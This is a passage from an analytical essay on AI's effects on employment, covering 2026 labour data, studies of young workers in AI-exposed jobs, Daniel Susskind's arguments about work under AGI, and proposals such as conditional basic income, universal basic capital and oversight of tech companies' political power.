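The November figures were weaker: employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 from the totals for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

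The labour force can stop growing because people give up looking for work, which could be a sign of a structural shortage of jobs that the unemployment rate doesn't measure. But the labour force also stops growing when immigration does. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

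Pay matters too, because in Susskind's model it falls while everyone still has a job. Rainey notes that hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so real pay fell. But prices have risen faster than wages many times for reasons unrelated to AI, and one such year is no reason to think that what the model describes is now happening.

White-collar employment looks weaker than total employment. In November the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* extends the growth in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 to the present. On that path the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*, which is 1.5 million,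 or about 4.5 percent, fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap arose because employers didn't hire people, not because they laid them off.

An old trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. They also found that in industries where AI use is widespread, entry-level postings in the year to June 2026 were 3 to 8 percent below their average since 2021. That average includes the boom, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. But entry-level postings hardly changed across the broader economy, so the boom alone probably does not explain the difference.

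Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services have increased their output while losing jobs since late 2022, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). British farms and factories also produced more with fewer workers, and those workers eventually found jobs in other industries. The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere suggest that this is happening again, which makes the white-collar gap look like a frictional problem, in which workers lack the skills for the jobs available.

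Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that kind of problem to grow. In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, they estimate that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers may have to leave shrinking occupations. That number ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending mainly on how fast employers automate. Only about one in seven of these workers could change occupations with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential.

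### Young workers

The most detailed evidence on who is not getting hired comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, then compared the groups' employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

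Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed groups now have 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

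Firms are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in them are not leaving or losing them more often than before. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to carry out tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Such knowledge seems to be giving some protection so far, though the Susskinds' idea of the AI fallacy implies that the protection won't last. If AI is doing the easier tasks that beginners used to do, Autor and Thompson's argument implies fewer jobs and higher pay. There are fewer jobs, but base pay has barely changed, perhaps because employers adjust it slowly.

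Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms and when they account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points. In a second sample of firms it falls to 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The payroll data cannot distinguish between two explanations for this. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates, or AI may be replacing what colleges teach, in which case removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI.

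Timing is also a problem, because exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain this way, because a return to normal should have ended in late 2022.

More worryingly, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the payroll sample between 2022 and 2024, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large US government survey of households. In their research summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so 19 percent is probably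 too high for the country as a whole.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in any of their comparisons. They used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. A broader measure, which included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, was nearly two points higher than the unemployment rate, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

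This is a careful test, but the survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise. It also counts as employed a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) covers pay as well as jobs, and its results are worse. Among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Both findings could be right, since an average for all graduates can hide losses among those with the most exposed degrees.

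The evidence on young workers so far suggests a frictional shortage of work at the start of white-collar careers. Jobs for them grew in less exposed occupations, and a graduate who takes one of those jobs for less pay has a different problem from one who can't find work. But this growth did not quite make up for the losses, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by 1.9 percent while employment in every older group grew. If the losses spread to experienced workers and less exposed occupations, and vacancies also fell, a structural shortage would become the better explanation.

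### What would remain under AGI

Employers in 2026 still have many tasks that machines do badly, so current data are weak evidence about a world with AGI. Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain once machines outdid people at everything. He argues that some would, because of what he calls general equilibrium limits, preference limits and moral limits, though he also finds a weakness in each.

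General equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is secretly the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because an hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's income. Slower knitters would give up much less, so they should do the knitting. Similarly, there could still be some tasks for people even if machines were better at everything.

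A simple example gives an idea of the pay. In an hour, a machine can do 100 units of task A or 10 of task B, and a person can do 1 of A or 5 of B. For each unit of B, the machine gives up 10 units of A and the person gives up only a fifth of a unit. The person should therefore do B. But if a machine-hour costs £20, a machine can do B for £2 a unit, and no customer has to pay a person more than that. Five units at £2 come to £10 an hour:

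Highest possible wage = cost of a machine-hour × 5 ÷ 10

If an hour of machine time costs £2, a person can earn at most £1 an hour. The wage could be lower, because people competing to do B may push its price down. The formula for this maximum is the same as the wage formula in Susskind's model, with 5 as the worker's productivity and 10 as the machine's.

The fall in the wage from £10 to £1 is less bad than it looks, because the price of both tasks also falls by nine-tenths, so the worker can still buy as much of each as before. But the worker can buy much less of anything that machines do not make cheaper, such as a home on scarce land. The outcome is worse if a machine-hour still costs £20 but machines become ten times better at B. The highest wage again falls to £1, but A costs as much as before, so the worker can afford only a tenth as much of it.

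These calculations assume that anyone can add more machines at the stated cost. If chips or electricity are scarce, users bid up the price of a machine-hour. At £100 an hour, a machine would do B for at least £10 a unit, and a person could earn up to £50. Comparative advantage can therefore support good wages while machines are scarce, but high prices also encourage investors to build more of them. Susskind's criticism of this limit is the one he made in his book, that the remaining tasks may not pay enough to live on.

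Susskind's preference limits apply where customers want a person to do the work even though a machine would do it better. Some like hand-made furniture for its own sake, and some enjoy watching people test their abilities. Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still follow chess once a computer was champion, but by 2022 the game was more popular than at any time since 1972. Customers may also want empathy. Susskind thinks machines can already recognise emotions well but cannot share them unless they become conscious, and a dying patient may want someone who shares their emotions. But customers often want only the result, as he and his father argued about the professions, and many gave up a friendly cashier for an automated checkout.

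Susskind objects that preferences for human work can change, and that people will usually give them up if the alternative is sufficiently better. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if the machine's diagnosis were much better, and people may even come to prefer art made by AI. Popular work doesn't necessarily provide many jobs either, since a few grandmasters can entertain millions of chess fans. A carer can look after only a few people at a time, so if preferences are to keep large numbers in work, most of the jobs will probably have to be in care, teaching and similar services.

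The moral limits concern tasks that people believe a human ought to do, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding to fire a weapon. Some think only a person can be accountable for such decisions, while others see value in being judged by a fellow human. Susskind also includes making sure that an AGI's actions fit human values, a task most researchers assume people should do.

He thinks these limits are secure only if they do not depend on results. For anyone who gives results some weight, a good enough machine would eventually justify handing over the decision. Even someone who gives them none might hesitate to reject automated courts if they convicted far fewer innocent people. A moral rule could survive without protecting many jobs. If the law required a human judge to pass every prison sentence but let machines prepare the cases and draft the reasons, a country might need only a fraction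 of the judges it has now.

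## Income, power and meaning in a world with less work

Daniel Susskind thinks more education is the best response to today's mismatch between workers and jobs, but only a partial one. In *Education*, a Gresham College lecture from May, Susskind (2026) points out that training deals with only one cause of frictional unemployment, the lack of skills. It doesn't bring jobs to the town where someone lives or change which jobs they are willing to take. If there were too few jobs for everyone, training would help some applicants get ahead of others without adding any jobs.

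### Advice for the nearer term

Governments have often tried to guess which skills will stay valuable and then teach them. Susskind uses coding as an example of how this goes wrong. In 2014 England began requiring state schools to teach it from the age of five, to give every child the computing skills to succeed in the 21st century. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had written 90 percent of its own code. Susskind concludes that nobody can identify "future-proof" skills.

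His own advice has also changed. In Carlsson-Szlezak's *Book Interview* (2020), a conversation with the chief economist of Boston Consulting Group, he said young people could either do what machines cannot or design and operate the machines. He preferred the second option because he expected its rewards to keep growing.

His 2026 book, *What Should My Children Do?*, starts instead from the uncertainty. He wants children to master literacy, numeracy and critical thinking, because more advanced skills rely on them, and to learn to use AI critically. In the lecture he proposes that students at every stage of education spend a third of their time using AI. Penguin Random House's summary of the book condenses his advice to "teach both, test both".

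The book relies heavily on an analogy between AI and the calculator, according to The Irish Times' *What Should My Children Do? by Daniel Susskind* (2026). Susskind himself noted the analogy's weakness in the lecture: a calculator's answers are reliable, whereas AI systems sometimes make things up. One researcher has collected almost 1,500 legal decisions involving invented material. Pupils therefore have to know enough to notice a wrong answer, which makes the case for teaching the basics stronger with AI than it was with calculators.

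Susskind is also enthusiastic about AI tutors. In the 1980s Benjamin Bloom reported that an average pupil with a personal tutor did better than 98 percent of pupils in an ordinary class. Later studies have generally found much smaller gains, and Bloom's tutors were people, so Susskind's hopes for software rest mainly on his own experience of using it. He also suggests simulations in which a junior lawyer could argue a major dispute against an AI opponent instead of spending years reviewing documents. Someone would have to pay for this training, but it could be valuable if firms stop needing juniors for routine work.

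He is most persuasive on adult education. An American public school pupil receives about $18,000 of state spending a year, while an adult receives on average about $10 through state-funded programmes. Singapore's scheme, which he considers the most ambitious, gives people over 40 a one-off credit of about $3,000. If nobody can predict which skills will matter, people need to be able to retrain thoroughly in mid-career, and these sums are too small to pay for that.

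Richard Murnane, one of the economists behind the routine-task theory that Susskind criticised, reviewed the book in *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI* (Murnane, 2026). He agrees that parents shouldn't steer children towards supposedly safe careers. But Daron Acemoglu expects soft skills to become more important, and Murnane is not persuaded by Susskind's argument against this. He cites research by Ben Weidmann and David Deming on the value of communication and teamwork. That research dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so it can't settle whether these skills will stay valuable once machines imitate empathy well.

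Susskind also expects the preference for human work to raise the value of care, teaching, nursing and the arts under AGI. But the pay in these jobs would depend on who had money to spend, since a frail person without an income can't hire a carer, however much she values one.

### The Big State

Most people get most of their income from a job, so wages are also how a society shares out what it produces. Daniel Susskind argues that if wages stop doing this well enough, only the state can take over. In *A World Without Work* he proposes a Big State that would share out income but leave production to companies, unlike twentieth-century central planning, which he thinks ended badly. Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, add that inequality could rise greatly after AGI even if many well-paid jobs remained, because more income might go to owners of capital. Redistribution could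 therefore be necessary even without mass unemployment.

Carlsson-Szlezak suggested that falling prices might spread some of the gains from automation. Carmakers have automated for decades without becoming hugely profitable, and much of the gain has gone to buyers as cheaper and better cars. Susskind replied that education and health care have become more expensive, particularly in the United States, and that low prices only help people who have enough money to spend. The last point is decisive for people with no income, but cheaper goods matter more to people on low wages than he allows.

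The Big State would tax large companies, owners of capital, and workers who still earn well. In Daniel Susskind's model, workers' share of income shrinks as machines improve, so a government that relied on taxing ordinary wages would lose revenue just as more people needed support.

It would distribute income through regular payments, and capital by giving citizens a stake in a public investment fund. It would also support the remaining work by helping workers bargain and by changing employers' incentives. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, a Brookings Institution paper, Susskind (2023) cites research on how the American tax system may encourage automation by treating investment in capital more favourably than investment in labour. If governments ended that advantage, firms would have less reason to replace workers merely to save tax.

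### Conditional basic income

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Daniel Susskind supports the payment but objects to the lack of conditions. He thinks people are willing to support one another through the state because they believe that everyone who can contribute does so, by working and paying taxes or at least by looking for a job. An unconditional payment would give people without paid work an income but no way to contribute or be seen contributing. He calls this a matter of "contributive justice", as distinct from distributive justice, which concerns who receives what.

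His alternative is a conditional basic income. A community would first decide who belongs to it, for example whether recent immigrants do. Members without paid work would then have to do something the community values, such as caring for people or volunteering. Susskind points out that 15 million people in the United Kingdom already volunteer regularly, and that Andy Haldane of the Bank of England valued this work at about £50 billion a year.

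Those figures come to about £3,300 per volunteer. Each person would have to contribute about three times as much to match a payment of £10,000, or most of the payment would be a transfer. Many of today's volunteers also have jobs or pensions, so their example doesn't show that people would volunteer after losing their work.

Susskind calls the link between conditions and solidarity "my theory", and there is some evidence against it. Alaska has paid its residents an unconditional dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the dividend remains popular. But it is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and most working-age recipients also have jobs. A payment large enough to live on might cause more resentment.

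The gross cost of any such scheme is easy to work out:

Cost as a share of GDP = payment × number of recipients ÷ GDP

By official estimates the United Kingdom had about 69 million people in 2024, of whom about 55 million were adults, and a GDP of about £2.9 trillion. A payment of £10,000 a year, somewhat less than the full state pension, would cost:

| Who receives £10,000 a year | People | Cost | Share of GDP |
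|---|---|---|---|
| Every resident | 69 million | £690 billion | 24% |
| Every adult | 55 million | £550 billion | 19% |
| Nine adults in ten | 49.5 million | £495 billion | 17% |
| Working-age people without a job | 11 million | £110 billion | 4% |

The net cost would be lower because the payment could replace some existing pensions and benefits, and taxes would recover part of it from people with high incomes. A rule against paying recent immigrants might exclude one adult in ten, but that would save only 2 percent of GDP and could leave those people with neither a wage nor a payment. Paying only people without jobs would save far more today, but the cost would rise to about 7.5 percent of GDP if half of working-age people had no job. Anyone who took a low-paid job would also lose the payment.

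Susskind responded to doubts about affordability in 2020 by saying that the pandemic had made governments much more willing to spend and that technology would make countries richer. The first argument looks weaker now, because the pandemic schemes were temporary and governments borrowed heavily to fund them. The second is stronger. If GDP doubled and the payment stayed at £10,000, the cost of paying every adult would fall from 19 to 9.5 percent of GDP, although voters would probably expect the payment to rise too.

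In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) uses an economic model to calculate that AI profits could fund a basic income costing 11 percent of GDP without additional taxes if AI were about five to six times as productive as existing automation. In Britain, that share of GDP would give each adult about £5,800 a year.

Profits can pay for a basic income only if governments can collect a share of them, but companies can move profits and investment to places with lower taxes. Governments can limit this by acting together. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, but the United States has since obtained an exemption from much of it for its multinationals. Those multinationals include most of the technology companies that the Big State would need to tax.

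Conditions are also a problem because officials would have to decide which activities count and check that people do them. Carlsson-Szlezak objected that work the community demands is quite different from volunteering, because someone else decides it is worthwhile. Susskind accepted that people could not spend all their time as they liked, and said part of it would belong to the community and part to them.

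This gives a lot of power to whoever judges the contributions. Someone could lose their only income because an official sees little value in their poetry, or because the government dislikes their campaigning. A broad list of activities and light checks would reduce that danger. But lighter checks would do less to reassure taxpayers that everyone is contributing, which was the reason for having conditions.

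### Universal basic capital and a digital dividend

Susskind was one of five editors of the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers* (Wladawsky-Berger 2026), a collection of 21 essays on the economics of transformative AI published in December 2025. Two of its proposals would support people without requiring them to contribute in return.

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels propose giving each citizen an account in a wealth fund, with the government putting in money for those who can't save. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality rises when the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate, because owners' wealth then grows faster than other people's incomes. The richest 10 percent of Americans own 93 percent of shares. Berggruen and Gardels think a basic income divides society into givers and takers, whereas shared ownership gives everyone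 an interest in the economy's success. This answers Susskind's worry about solidarity differently, since shareholders don't have to justify their dividends.

They exaggerate the contrast with a basic income. Taxing capital to fund a basic income lowers owners' after-tax return, so it does affect the process Piketty described. A government that fills people's accounts with tax revenue is also redistributing. Ownership may still be more secure, because a later government could find it harder to confiscate accounts than to cut a benefit.

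The main difficulty is the amount of capital required. At a 4 percent return, a yearly income of £10,000 requires £250,000. For 55 million British adults, that comes to £13.75 trillion, nearly five times GDP. Berggruen and Gardels consider Australia's pension savings perhaps the best example. Those savings now exceed the country's GDP, but they took more than thirty years to accumulate and depend on contributions from employment.

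The seed money they discuss is small by comparison. They describe a proposed 1 percent tax on large companies' data-dependent revenue in California. Based on 2021 figures, it would have raised $434 million a year, or about $14 per adult. They expect it would raise much more today, but even ten times as much would be only $140 per adult. Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, give eligible children $1,000 to invest until they are 18. At 5 percent a year above inflation, that would grow to about $2,400. Much larger deposits could help people who are children now, but no fund of this kind could replace lost wages within a few years.

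Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes policies to deal with uncertainty about how much work AI will remove. Her adjustment insurance would extend unemployment benefits for workers displaced by AI, retrain them and provide wage insurance, which makes up part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. This suits frictional unemployment. For structural unemployment, her digital dividend is a better fit. It would be a small payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and the government could increase it if jobs became scarce across the economy. She says research has generally found that generous support discourages work only to a limited extent, and that this effect matters less when there are too few jobs.

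Officials running the insurance would have to decide whether AI had cost a worker the job. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance instead, because nobody knows yet who will need help. Both kinds of insurance would miss many young people. If employers have mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off, as the Burning Glass Institute found, many of those affected never had a job to insure. The dividend would reach them, but it would be small at first. A government could raise it gradually and see whether voters turned against it, which would also test Susskind's theory of solidarity.

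### The political power of technology companies

Sharing the proceeds of AI would still leave a few companies in control of the machines. Susskind worries less about these companies' economic power than about their political power, meaning their influence on liberty, democracy and social justice. Competition authorities look at prices, profits and market concentration, and can break up a company that abuses its position. But a company that charges its users nothing can still shape what they read and how they argue about politics. His examples are Facebook's role in the 2016 American election and Twitter's effect on political debate. He thinks economists are poorly equipped to judge such effects.

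He therefore proposes a Political Power Oversight Authority, with a different kind of staff from a competition authority. It would be independent of the state, because states can abuse this power too. He cites the Chinese government's surveillance of its citizens as a reason not to nationalise the companies. Carlsson-Szlezak doubted that any such body could stay above politics when large companies already have so much influence in government. Independence is also only a partial answer, because the authority would need legal powers to force companies to open their systems to inspection, and the state that granted those powers could withdraw them.

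In the May lecture Susskind said that we have "almost nothing" with which to identify abuses of political power. That leaves out the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights. The European Commission enforces the Act, so enforcement lacks the independence he wants, but the Act does address political effects directly. Competition law can also help, because a company that shares its audience with several rivals has less influence over public debate.

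The Big State could make the problem worse, because a government that relied on a few AI companies to fund everyone's income would have a strong reason not to restrain them.

### Would people miss work?

Economists usually model work as something unpleasant that people do for the wage, but in public many economists take the opposite view. Acemoglu, for example, argues that good jobs, not redistribution, give people purpose. In the Brookings paper, Susskind concludes that the link between work and meaning varies between people, jobs and periods, and that work is at most one way to find meaning.

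Daniel Susskind cites a survey of 17 advanced economies in which 25 percent of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gives their lives meaning. In other surveys, almost 70 percent of American workers were either not engaged in their work or actively disengaged from it, and only half got a sense of identity from it. Almost 40 percent of people in Britain thought their work made no meaningful contribution to the world. He also notes that Plato would have barred artisans from citizenship and that Aristotle thought their way of life ignoble.

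The surveys support his claim that people differ, but they don't show that work matters little to most people. The 25 percent who mentioned work did so unprompted, and it was among the three most common answers in 12 of the 17 countries. The Greek evidence reflects the opinions of educated men who could leave manual work to others, and the people who did that work, such as potters, may have thought differently.

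Research on unemployment is a harder test of his view. In the early 1930s the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. Although they had more free time, people became apathetic, borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties. Many later studies have found that unemployment substantially lowers life satisfaction, even after accounting for lost income.

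Susskind doubts that this would still hold if most adults did not work, because the studies come from societies organised around work. Marienthal is some evidence against him, since joblessness was normal there and life still became emptier. But the villagers had become poor suddenly, in a country where people still expected a respectable adult to have a job. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data from the 1990s that unemployed people's wellbeing suffered less when more of the people around them were unemployed. Retired people have no job, and few people think less of them for it. Part of the harm probably comes from falling short of what others expect, and that part could fade. The harm from losing company and a daily routine might remain unless something else provided them.

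This uncertainty affects the choice of policy. A job guarantee, under which the state offers a job to anyone who wants one, has an advantage over a universal basic income if work is hard to replace as a source of meaning. If people can find meaning elsewhere, the basic income leaves them freer to look for it. Susskind's conditional basic income falls between the two, because recipients must do some activity, but not necessarily a job.

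### Leisure policy

Governments have many policies to prepare people for work, and Susskind wants them to think about leisure policies too. He points out that the British government already influences leisure by encouraging children to swim and ride bicycles and by making museums free. Schools could also take on a different purpose. *What's the Purpose of K-12 Education in the Age of Automation?* (Klein, 2021) describes Susskind's view that a liberal arts education would matter more as people looked for meaningful ways to spend their time.

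This conflicts with the liberal principle of neutrality, which holds that the state should not favour one idea of a good life over another. A strong version requires policies to help different ways of life equally, while a weak version only bars governments from choosing policies in order to promote one of them. Susskind argues that a shortage of work would make even the weak version impractical, because nobody could make a full case for a basic income or a job guarantee without deciding how much work matters to a good life.

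He is right about the strong version, since any choice between the two would help some ways of life more than others. The weak version could still hold, because a government could pay a basic income and also fund swimming pools, libraries and workshops on the ground that people should choose for themselves. His conditional basic income is harder to defend this way, because a person who refused every approved activity would lose the payment.
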